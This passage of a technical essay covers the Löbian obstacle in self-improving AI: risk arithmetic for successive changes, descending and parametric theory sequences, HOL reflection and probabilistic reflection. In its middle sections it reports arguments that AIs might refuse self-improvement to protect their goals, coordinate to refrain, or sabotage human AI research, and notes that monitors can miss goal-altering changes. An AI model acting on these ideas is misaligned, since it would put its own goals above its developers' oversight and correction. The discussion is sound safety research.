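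If the margin starts at 0.99, its expected value stays at or above 0.99 however many changes follow. Since the margin cannot exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is at least 99 percent. The AI can take a risk at one step if it expects a gain in safety to make up for it, for example because it will learn from the change how to avoid a worse mistake later.

Fallenstein replies that this allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that most changes would still need extremely high confidence. Arithmetic supports the need for high confidence. The chances of first losing the AI's goals at each step add up to the total risk, because a first loss can happen only once. If the total is under 1 percent over a billion steps, the average chance per step is under 1 in 100 billion, whether or not the errors are independent. The martingale also provides no way to measure the margin.

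But the AI doesn't need separate evidence of this quality for every change. Suppose one checker approves all of them, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that it has a flaw that will ever matter. The total risk is at most 0.5 percent, whether the AI makes a hundred changes or a billion. This makes formal proof attractive, because a billion theorems can all rest on the same axioms and checker. In principle, another method could have this advantage too, if its errors came from a few shared causes that people could examine closely before the first change.

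The risk from each change can also fall over time. If the first change has a 0.9 percent risk and each later one has a tenth of the risk before it, the total never exceeds 1 percent, however many changes the AI makes. An AI might achieve something like this if each improvement made it much better at judging the next. However, later changes may also be more radical, and it is hard to see why the AI's judgement should always improve faster than the changes become harder to judge.

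Reversing bad changes helps most when there are few changes. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 alters the AI's goals, and a monitor catches and reverses 90% of these. Each change then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering the goals permanently. That is low enough for a hundred changes, which carry a total risk of about 1%. To keep the total risk at 1% over a billion changes, the monitor could miss only 1 in 100 million harmful changes.

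Outside reviewers can lower the risk further if they make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1 harmful change in 1,000 will both miss only 1 in a million. Copies of one AI model may overlook the same changes, in which case the second reviewer adds little.

### Small errors that grow

An agent may have reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem to distrust its own future changes. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that perfectly rational agents keep their goals if they foresee the effects of a change and judge those effects by their current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak found that this does not hold for agents whose choices are slightly imperfect.

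Their agent can earn up to 1 point per step and cares less about later points, multiplying their value by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the most it can hope for from any moment onwards is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 points of present value. At each decision it may choose an option whose value falls short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, the value it loses from step t onwards is:

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

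If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 points at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and all 10 at step 67. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A change that will destroy everything 66 steps from now lowers the agent's present estimate of value by less than 0.01 points, so the agent may accept it as a negligible mistake.

Mistaken goals or beliefs do not compound in this way. If an agent always chooses perfectly but its measure of value is off by ε = 0.01, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 points however long it runs, because it never makes a change that looks harmful by that measure.

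These worst cases assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, but they still give a cautious agent a reason to hold back. Proving that its successor's theory is sound would not be enough to remove that reason, because the agent would also have to stop treating disasters in the distant future as negligible.

### Would an AI refuse to build a better one?

Economists and lawyers have reached a similar conclusion without using mathematical logic. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. An AI that wants to make paperclips considers switching on another AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI will lose its resources if the new AI is stronger than it, has different interests, and wants more than it could take from agents no stronger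 than the paperclip AI. Gans proves that the paperclip AI leaves the other one off. The proof assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers those assumptions too strong and argues for a broader claim. Most AIs that could improve themselves, Salib writes, would have good reasons not to, because a more capable AI would threaten them just as it would threaten people. The argument takes three premises from the standard case for AI risk:

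- A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
- Almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and to acquire power and resources.
- Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.

An AI might try to avoid the danger by copying its own goal into its successor. Salib gives two reasons this could fail. If the goal is to make as many paperclips *itself* as possible, a successor with the same instruction becomes a competitor for steel. The AI may also have learned a different goal from the one its programmers wrote down. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same rewards, finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the programmers' measure, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI can't just copy its real goal,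 because that goal is spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

Whether an AI holds back then depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognizing the danger, or aligning a successor. Salib finds that in three of the six possible orders, the AI learns to align a successor in time to improve without pausing. In the other three, it stops at some point until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognize the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment, because many people understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

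Salib's argument depends on the difficulty of alignment, not on a need for proof, and the Löbian obstacle is at most a small part of that difficulty. If an AI could reliably determine its successor's goals, it might accept 99.9 percent confidence, and Salib's reason for refusing to improve would largely disappear even though Löb's theorem still applied. A proof that the successor reasons soundly would also not help an AI that could not write down its own goal, because it could not state what the successor should achieve.

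### Objections to the argument for refusal

Many improvements seem to pose little risk to an AI's goals, such as buying faster processors, learning more about the world, using a calculator, or making temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but adds that a large enough increase in speed might also change an AI's behaviour and priorities. This is possible, though a modest increase seems unlikely to do so. An AI that accepted only the safest improvements might therefore still become far more capable.

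Commenters also suggested that the AI could change itself gradually, keep backups and undo any change that altered its goals. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that a successor with different goals would not want to return to the old ones. The AI might be able to stop just before its goals changed, but probably only if it could monitor the relevant parameters. Salib's reply is convincing when the successor controls the backups, but the successor's wishes matter less if people or a separate program control them.

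It is also uncertain how long any pause would last. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post with a similar argument, concludes that a misaligned AI cannot improve rapidly unless it can solve alignment itself. If alignment is only just beyond human ability, an AI slightly more capable than people might solve it and resume improving itself.

Events since 2024 have not clearly tested Salib's prediction. At the time, GPT-4 could explain the danger but did not appear to be very good at AI research. Models have since taken on much more of that research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows no sign of a plateau. But people still decide which models to train, so this is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it made that decision itself.

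### Keeping part of the system fixed

Designers can avoid much of the problem by letting the AI improve everything except certain parts, such as its goal, the program that approves changes or the basic learning procedure. The AI then never has to approve a replacement for the approval program, which is where the Löbian obstacle causes the most trouble. Current AI models already develop somewhat like this, since a training procedure chosen by people adjusts their parameters. But the designers have to give up the naturalistic principle, under which an agent must justify even its own unchanged approval program by proof.

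How much this limits capability depends on what stays fixed. A fixed proof checker limits it little, as earlier examples showed, because the program that suggests proofs can keep improving. A fixed learning procedure could limit it more if a much better one existed, but a system might become very powerful before that mattered. In that case, the obstacle matters much less to someone who wants a capable and safe AI rather than one that can rewrite everything without limit.

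A fixed outer layer does not guarantee control over what develops inside it. Training can produce a system whose workings nobody understands, and some part of that system might pursue its own goals, including building a successor outside the fixed framework. A proof that every such part stays within limits would solve this, but nobody knows how to prove that for a large learned system. Results about how the system behaves after unlimited training would not be enough, because it could do harm long before then.

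If developers also let the approval process change, they face the original problem again. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement process may relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so developers must recheck any guarantees they established for the old process. The survey treats it as an open question whether authorized goals and limits on behaviour persist when AI systems revise and reuse these processes over long series of updates.

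### Rivals and the standard of acceptance

An agent that refuses to improve may still lose its goals if a competitor overtakes it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a successor would abandon its goals. With no rivals, it can keep them safe by doing nothing. But suppose a rival with unrelated goals has a 40 percent chance of taking over if the agent does nothing, and no chance if it builds the successor. Waiting then preserves the agent's goals with probability 60 percent, and building preserves them with probability 80 percent, so even an agent that cares only about preserving its goals should build.

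Restraint also has to be nearly universal. If 100 agents could each start a cycle of improvement, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only 37 percent. Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people do, by showing one another their code, as the FairBots did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or by predicting what an exact copy would decide. Salib also suggests that very few AIs might be able to improve themselves at first, and that AIs could sabotage human research to prevent others from building a more capable AI. If the agents are copies of one model, their decisions will tend to agree, which raises the chance that they all refrain above 37 percent but also raises the chance that they all go ahead.

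Developers who want better models would oppose such restraint, and they can retrain an AI that refuses or give the work to another. A coding agent that aims only to finish its assigned task, such as speeding up a training program, has no long-term goals to protect, so Salib's argument gives it no reason to object.

Some agents might also value progress for its own sake. A commenter in *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom*, a forum discussion about rapid self-improvement ("foom"), considers AIs whose goal is to get better at improving capabilities. Such an AI needs its successor to share very little with it, and only has to avoid damage severe enough to prevent further progress. This is much easier than preserving a detailed set of values, but it offers people no protection.

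An agent's distrust of its successor limits its growth when the agent demands more confidence than its methods can supply, has the power to refuse, and loses little by waiting. The amount of risk it accepts can greatly affect how capable it becomes. Suppose each available change would make an agent 10 percent better at achieving its goal but has a 9 percent chance of destroying it. An agent that maximizes expected achievement accepts, since 0.91 × 1.1 is slightly more than 1. If it accepts 100 such changes, it has about 1 chance in 12,500 of surviving, but if it survives, it is nearly 14,000 times as capable as when it started. An agent that insists on a 99 percent chance of survival rejects the first change and stays as it is. Both agents may use the same theory, in which case Löb's theorem places the same limits on what they can prove, and their growth differs only because they accept different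 levels of risk.

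## Can layered or parametric theories let an agent trust an equal?

The sequence of theories T+1, T+2 and so on runs out because each parent has to give its successor a lower-numbered theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) consider numbering the theories the other way. The first agent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, the next uses T₂, and each theory contains the soundness schema for the one after it. Every agent could then approve its successor, and since the numbers go up, the agents would never run out of theories.

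In the simplest version, each Tₙ consists of PA plus the conditional "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every formula φ. This sequence has no last theory to start from, so its designers cannot build it one theory at a time, as they can with the ladder. They have to define it by self-reference, which the diagonal lemma allows.

### Why the simplest version is inconsistent

Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and let PA + E be PA with E as an extra axiom.

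1. Suppose E is true. Then some theory in the sequence is consistent, for example T₅.
2. T₅ contains the soundness schema for T₆, so it proves that T₆ is consistent. It therefore proves E.
3. T₅ also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + E proves. Since T₅ is consistent, PA + E is consistent too.

PA can carry out these steps for any number in place of 5. PA + E therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA + E is inconsistent. PA therefore disproves E, which means it proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Each theory contains PA, so it proves that the next theory is inconsistent. But it also proves that the next theory is consistent, which is a contradiction.

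The argument uses only one consequence of the soundness schema, that each theory proves the next consistent. The endless sequence found by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay also has this property, yet all its theories are sound. The argument fails for their sequence because PA cannot prove the single general statement that every theory in it proves the next consistent, so PA cannot carry out step 2 for an unspecified number. Any repair of the descending sequence has to block the argument in a similar way.

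### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff's solution attaches a condition to each theory's trust in the next. The condition refers to ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory that is much stronger than PA. The extra axioms of Tₙ become:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

An agent that uses T₇ can decode the number 7 and check that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can verify this calculation, so T₇ proves the result too and obtains the whole soundness schema for T₈. If ZF is consistent, the same check succeeds for every n, and every parent can approve its successor. But PA cannot prove that the check always succeeds, because that would prove ZF consistent.

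To see why these theories are consistent, suppose first that ZF is inconsistent and that 1,000 is the lowest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition then fails in T₁₀₀₀, so its extra axioms add nothing to PA. T₉₉₉ contains the soundness schema for T₁₀₀₀, which makes it equivalent to PA+1. T₉₉₈ is equivalent to PA+2, and so on back to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+1000. ZF proves that each of these theories is consistent. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.

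If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove this and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because any contradiction provable in them is provable in T₀.

The repair has a serious flaw because every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the sequence. The condition on trust then holds for every n, and PA can prove this. PA can also prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. In the enlarged Tₙ, the soundness schema implies that if Tₙ₊₁ proved ZF inconsistent, ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. So Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this, and adding the axiom to Tₙ₊₁ produces no contradiction. The earlier argument about E therefore applies, and all the enlarged theories are inconsistent.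 Since adding "ZF is consistent" to Tₙ produces a contradiction, Tₙ must already prove that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that uses T₇ can thus verify that 7 does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and can do the same for any other number it checks. It also proves that some number does encode one, but it can never find that number. Visser's sequence of theories has the same defect. If someone offers the agent a program that runs a pump until it finds a contradiction in ZF, the agent will prove that the pump eventually stops, which is false if ZF is consistent.

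### An agent that puts things off for ever

A false belief of this kind can make an agent fail at a very simple task. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons, "If I wait now, at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine. Either way, I will press the button eventually, so I can wait." The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

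This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky wrote about in one of the notes listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). The agent errs by trusting its later self's reasoning without limit. A theory that contained its own soundness schema would allow this reasoning, but it would be inconsistent and so prove everything. Herreshoff's theories are more troubling because they allow it despite being consistent.

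In Herreshoff's sequence, the agent at step 0 uses T₀, the agent at step 1 uses T₁, and so on. Each agent can trust the next, so each can prove that if it waits, a later agent will press the button. A consistent theory can prove this because it also proves the false claim that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. According to T₀, the chain of trust breaks at the first such number, where the agent has no general reason to trust its successor and so presses the button itself. If ZF is consistent, there is no such number, and every agent waits.

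An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids this problem because it cannot prove that its later self reasons soundly. The argument for waiting fails, so the agent presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. They add that any solution to the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back, and that one attempt to avoid the obstacle with probabilities suffers from almost the same paradox.

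Soundness is enough to prevent this kind of endless delay. An agent waits only if it has proved that someone will press the button later. If its theory is sound, what it proved is true, so someone does press the button. A workable chain therefore needs theories that are sound as well as consistent, at least about the agents' goals.

### Trusting claims about what never happens

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) changes Herreshoff's construction to achieve this. The new Tₙ adds one axiom to PA: if n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A proof much like the earlier one shows that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Every added axiom is then true, so the theories are sound and do not prove that ZFC is inconsistent. The argument that exposed Herreshoff's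 flaw fails here because adding "ZFC is consistent" to a consistent theory may make it inconsistent.

Each parent now knows only that its successor's theory is consistent. That is too little for many goals, but it is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose the goal is that nobody ever overwrites a certain file, and a program can simulate the agent's world. The successor finds a proof in T₈ that an action is safe for the file. If the action were in fact unsafe, someone would overwrite the file at some particular time, such as step 5,000. PA could verify this by simulating 5,000 steps, and since T₈ contains PA, T₈ would prove both that the file is safe and that it is not. The parent's theory, T₇, proves that T₈ is consistent, so the parent can infer that any action the successor proves safe is safe, without knowing which one it will choose.

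Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to agents that maximize a reward, as long as later rewards count for less. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A successor has proved that some action is at least as good as the default. If the default would earn 1 at the first step, it is worth at least 0.5. If the action earns nothing for three steps, it can be worth at most 0.125, the total weight of all later steps, so three steps are enough to refute the successor's claim. Every false claim of this kind can be refuted after a finite number of steps, so the parent can treat "at least as good" as a claim that something never happens.

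The weights also prevent procrastination. If pressing the button yields 1 at the step when it happens and nothing at other steps, pressing it now is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth at most 0.25. A sound theory therefore cannot prove that waiting is at least as good.

Agents in this chain lose very little as it goes on. Each theory proves that the next one is consistent, which the next one cannot prove about itself. But Fallenstein shows that from some point onwards all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. On the ordinary ladder, the ordinal falls at every handover.

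In 2001 the logician Dan Willard described theories that prove their own consistency. A parent and successor could share such a theory, which might help if consistency is enough for some goals. Gödel's theorem does not apply to these theories because they are weak. None of them can prove that every two numbers have a product, and the ones that prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, rather than for more restricted kinds, cannot prove that every two numbers have a sum either. Willard found that these theories cannot prove their own soundness schema, only an approximation to it. A parent and successor that shared one would therefore still be unable to infer, in general, that a statement is true because A0 proved it.

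### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein's other workaround, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It first appeared in a 2012 forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, which explains it through a game. A player starts with a score of 1. In each round, an opponent shows the player a program, and the player can keep the score and leave, double it and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, that program makes the next round's choice. The opponent wants the player to self-destruct, so the player should double only if the program shown never self-destructs and applies this same test to the programs it is shown.

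Programs that rely on the ladder of theories also run out of theories in this game. Readers of the post suggested a program that accepts any other program if it can prove that the two behave identically. This program could accept copies of itself forever, but not a program that made better choices. Yudkowsky also objected that such designs treat changes to the agent's own code as a special case, so the agent would not give the same trust to a copy of itself that it built from transistors. This conflicts with the naturalistic principle.

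Parametric polymorphism takes its name from programming, where a polymorphic function works on many types of data. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged works equally well on numbers and text. Fallenstein wanted a theory whose proofs would similarly work at every level of the ladder at once. The theory, Tκ, consists of PA with a new symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives its extra axioms in the following form, where □ means "provable in Tκ":

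If κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

There is one such axiom for every formula φ. Suppose Tκ proves "the tank will not overflow in the next κ hours". If κ is above 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the tank will not overflow in the next κ − 1 hours. So the agent can rely on what its own theory proves, but only after reducing κ by 1.

### Why the theory is sound

Tκ is sound in the sense that all its theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on κ, starting from 0.

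If κ is 0, the extra axioms are true because they apply only when κ is above 0. The axioms of PA are true too, so every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is 0.

Now suppose that every theorem is true when κ is 6. If κ is 7, the extra axioms state that whatever Tκ proves is true with κ replaced by 6, which is what we supposed. So the axioms, and everything that follows from them, are true when κ is 7. The same step leads from any whole number to the next, so the theorems are true for every whole number κ.

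Löb's theorem still applies to Tκ. If φ does not mention κ, the new axiom reduces to "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". An agent that could prove κ > 0 would have the ordinary soundness schema for such sentences. But the agent cannot prove this, because every theorem of Tκ has to be true when κ is 0.

### Three generations with κ = 3

The agents' goal must also include κ. An agent may take an action only if Tκ proves that the action will be safe for κ steps, including the step in which the agent acts. Suppose A builds B, B builds C, and C builds D, one generation per step, and all four use Tκ and follow this rule.

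Before A can build B, it must prove that doing so is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, A first shows that the act of building B is harmless, which covers one step. It then sees from B's code that B will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, B's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together these make κ safe steps, so A can complete its proof without predicting what B will do.

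When κ is 3, A's guarantee extends through the generations like this:

| Agent | Acts at step | Value of κ in A's argument | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | None |

The count falls by 1 at each handover, but each agent also acts one step later than its parent. All the guarantees therefore end after step 3, so A loses nothing by relying on B for one step fewer.

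When B considers building C, it uses the same theory and the same rule as A. B therefore starts with the same number as its parent, whereas a successor on the ladder starts with a smaller one. The value 2 appears only in A's argument about B. B's proof is also valid for κ = 3, so B's guarantee covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and C's covers steps 3, 4 and 5.

The agents prove only that the chain is safe for κ steps, but a person who accepts the soundness proof can see that it is safe forever. A's proof is valid for any value of κ, whether 3, 300 or 3 million. If a disaster were going to happen at step 5,000, its conclusion would be false for κ = 5,000, so no disaster can happen at that step or any other.

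### What the agent still cannot do

An agent that uses Tκ reasons as if its guarantees run out after some final step, but it can never identify that step. It cannot prove that κ is above 100, because its theorems hold when κ is 0, or that κ is below 100, because they also hold when κ is 100. This limit is useful because if the agent could prove that κ was 100, its goal would give it no reason to prevent a disaster at step 101. Instead, it can never approve a plan that leads to a disaster at step 101, because a proof that the plan is safe for κ steps would be false for κ = 101.

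The agent also cannot fully rely on the theorems of an exact copy that works beside it, even though it can rely on the copy's decisions. Suppose the copy proves that opening a valve is safe for κ steps. The copy's own rule allows it to open the valve. But if the first agent knows only that the copy has a proof, it can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. No time has passed to make up the missing step, so the agent cannot open the valve itself. It could ask for the proof and check it, as Weaver's machine M does with its assistant. Otherwise it would have to let the copy open the valve.

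Tκ is weak, too. In any proof of a sentence that doesn't mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout, which makes the extra axioms trivial and leaves a proof in PA. An agent using Tκ therefore cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which is unprovable in PA. Its designers could build the theory on set theory instead, which would let every generation prove much more, but they would have to choose that base at the start.

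*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* suggests another way to strengthen the theory, by adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on. The enlarged theory is consistent because any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some number is large enough to satisfy them all. It can prove everything that any theory in the ladder can. But it cannot trust itself in the same way. If □ in the soundness axioms meant "provable in the enlarged theory", that theory would prove κ > 0 and so would have the ordinary soundness schema for sentences without κ. By Löb's theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

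Some goals don't divide into steps. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps. When κ is 0, this means pressing it immediately, so Tκ cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. The agent avoids the procrastination paradox, but it has to press the button at once even if waiting a day would do no harm. The 2012 post also leaves open whether the method works for agents that maximize expected utility rather than accepting safe actions and rejecting others.

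### Counting with ordinals

In 2014 one researcher tried to remove the agent's belief that its guarantees would end by letting κ stand for an ordinal instead of a finite number. The *tiling agents* entry on LessWrong lists this as transfinite parametric polymorphism. If an agent knew that κ was at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, it would know that the chain of successors could continue past any finite number of steps. If κ was at least ω + 1, the agent would also know that its immediate successor would know this. At ω·2, it would know that every later agent would know it too.

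The researcher withdrew the proposal because it contained an error. The proof that parents can approve successors replaces κ with κ − 1, which is possible for every whole number above 0, but ω has no ordinal immediately before it. An agent with κ = ω would have to choose a finite number for its successor, and it has no rule for choosing one. Soares had also pointed out, more generally, that counting down from a higher ordinal, as with the ladder, cannot produce an endless chain.

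Ordinals may still help with deadlines. An agent that has to press a button eventually could start with ω and put off choosing a deadline. At some later handover, it would have to replace ω with a finite number, such as a million, and it or a successor would then have to press the button within that many steps. Soares described this as one way to let parametric polymorphism handle more complicated goals, though goals that resemble the procrastination paradox remained difficult.

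### Trying it in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a version of these ideas in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs (a proof assistant) and uses higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), little hands-on work had been done on modelling such systems inside themselves. Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

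Fallenstein and Kumar built a copy of HOL inside HOL, which they call inner HOL. They wanted to prove statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a collection of mathematical objects that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar then constructed a model in which inner terms mean the same as the corresponding terms outside. Their program builds such a model automatically for a given φ, in about 1,800 lines of code supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

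By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot do this without an additional assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. This leads to another ladder, with large cardinals in place of soundness schemas. Outer HOL can trust an inner HOL that assumes no such cardinals if it assumes one itself, and an inner HOL that assumes one if it assumes two.

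A technique called model polymorphism avoids running out of levels by using a variable t, which has much the same role as κ. One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with any new version, including one with a different procedure for approving updates. The system installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that, for every t, if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then that version and its later updates are safe for t updates.

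Suppose we want the original system to be safe for three updates, and we assume that three nested inaccessible cardinals exist. We can then trust the first new version's proof for two updates, using two cardinals. Within that argument, we can trust the second version's proof for one update, using one cardinal, and nothing further is needed after the third update. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to worry about. The same reasoning works for any finite number of updates, so the designers can verify the replacement procedure once. To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, they must assume that any finite number of nested inaccessible cardinals exists. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study.

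According to MIRI, the hardest unexpected problem came from HOL's polymorphism. HOL allows a statement to leave some of its types unspecified, and the model has to be larger than any type the statement mentions. An automatic proof fails if the statement mentions the type that contains the model, because that type would then have to be larger than itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar proved the logical principle that such an operating system would need, but left building a working self-modifying program to later research. MIRI named toy agents that reason with model polymorphism as the next step. The theorem prover Milawa could already replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the new checker would accept only theorems the old one could prove. That rule allows a faster checker but not one with stronger axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their approach could instead require a proof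 that everything the new checker accepts is true, which might allow the new checker to prove more than the old one.

### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Every construction here compromises, because Łełyk and Walsh's theorem shows that no program can generate an endless chain of sound theories with the full soundness schema. Herreshoff's theories have the full schema but are unsound. Fallenstein's descending theories are sound, but a parent can rely on its successor only for claims that something never happens. Tκ is sound and never changes, but κ drops by 1 whenever an agent relies on a proof it has not checked.

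MIRI's *New report* (2015) considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but presents agents that do so as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. The mathematics is still unfinished. Amin (2026) lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions for self-modifying systems.

Even so, the existing constructions show that another logical arrangement can let a parent approve its successor, which refutes one premise of the strong claim. An agent whose goal is never to overwrite its backups can use Fallenstein's T₀ and build a faster successor that uses T₁, starting a chain in which every parent has a proof that its successor will not overwrite the backups. Löb's theorem does not limit the length of that chain or how much faster each successor can be.

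## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

The workarounds in logic all keep the rule that an agent acts only on proof. An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need certainty about its successor, so it might be able to trust one that reasons exactly as it does. It can gather evidence by testing the successor, but it may also have to judge reasoning it cannot test. It then needs to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own beliefs. Löb's theorem does not apply to these probabilistic beliefs, but researchers have found it much harder to prove that an agent with them would approve its successors.

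### Truth and its replacement

Arithmetic can express "the sentence with code n has a proof in PA". In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that it cannot express "the sentence with code n is true". Write 'φ' for the code number of φ. As Majumdar states the theorem in *Diminishing Returns*, no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies the following condition for every sentence φ of that language:

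True('φ') holds exactly when φ is true.

If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence G equivalent to "True('G') does not hold", so G would be true exactly when it was not true.

This matters for trust because a theory that could define truth for its own sentences could attempt to prove its own soundness directly, by showing that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true. Tarski's theorem rules out the definition of truth that this proof needs.

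MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the usual responses. The most popular is to discuss the truth of one language in a second, richer language, but then discussing the truth of the second language requires a third, and so on. Another response treats sentences like G as undefined, neither true nor false. But then the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many useful self-referential statements become undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

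Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different replacement for truth. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, and its language contains a symbol for P, so it can also have beliefs about its own probabilities. The scheme is called probabilistic reflection. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post that announced the result, Yudkowsky gives its main principle. For all rational numbers a and b:

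If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Suppose the system gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.95. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.94 and 0.96, and between 0.9499 and 0.9501. It can be certain of the figure to within any margin, however small, but it doesn't have to be certain that the figure is exactly 0.95.

### "You assign me less than 30 percent"

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if a system gives it a probability of 29 percent and false if the system gives it 30 percent.

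Suppose P(W) = 0.2. This lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so by the reflection principle the system is certain that its probability for W is below 0.3. W asserts exactly this, so the system is certain of W and P(W) = 1, which is a contradiction. Now suppose P(W) = 0.4. The system is certain that its probability for W is above 0.3, so it is certain that W is false and P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every other value except 0.3.

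The value 0.3 works only because the principle leaves a margin. W is true just when the system's probability for W is below 0.3, so a system that was certain this probability was exactly 0.3 would conclude that W is false and give it probability 0. Under the principle, the system is certain that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not whether it is below 0.3. It gives a 30 percent chance to the probability being slightly below 0.3 and a 70 percent chance to it being 0.3 or slightly above, so P(W) = 0.3.

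A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called this limitation modest and compared it to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

### Why the existence proof gives no algorithm

Satisfying the principle for one sentence is easy, but the system has to satisfy it for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to one another. The proof starts with all the ways of assigning probabilities that obey the usual laws and give the axioms probability 1. It links each assignment P to the set of assignments under which "my probabilities" match the actual values of P to within any margin. A solution is an assignment that belongs to its own set.

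For W alone, we can graph the matching value against the actual probability. If the actual probability of W is 0.2, anyone who knows this is certain of W, so the only matching value is 1. At 0.5, the only matching value is 0. At exactly 0.3, the margin leaves open which side of 0.3 the probability falls on, so every value from 0 to 1 matches. The graph therefore stays at 1 until 0.3, drops straight down to 0 and stays there. The diagonal line, on which the matching value equals the actual probability, must cross this drop at 0.3. Without the margin, the graph would have a gap in place of the drop, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

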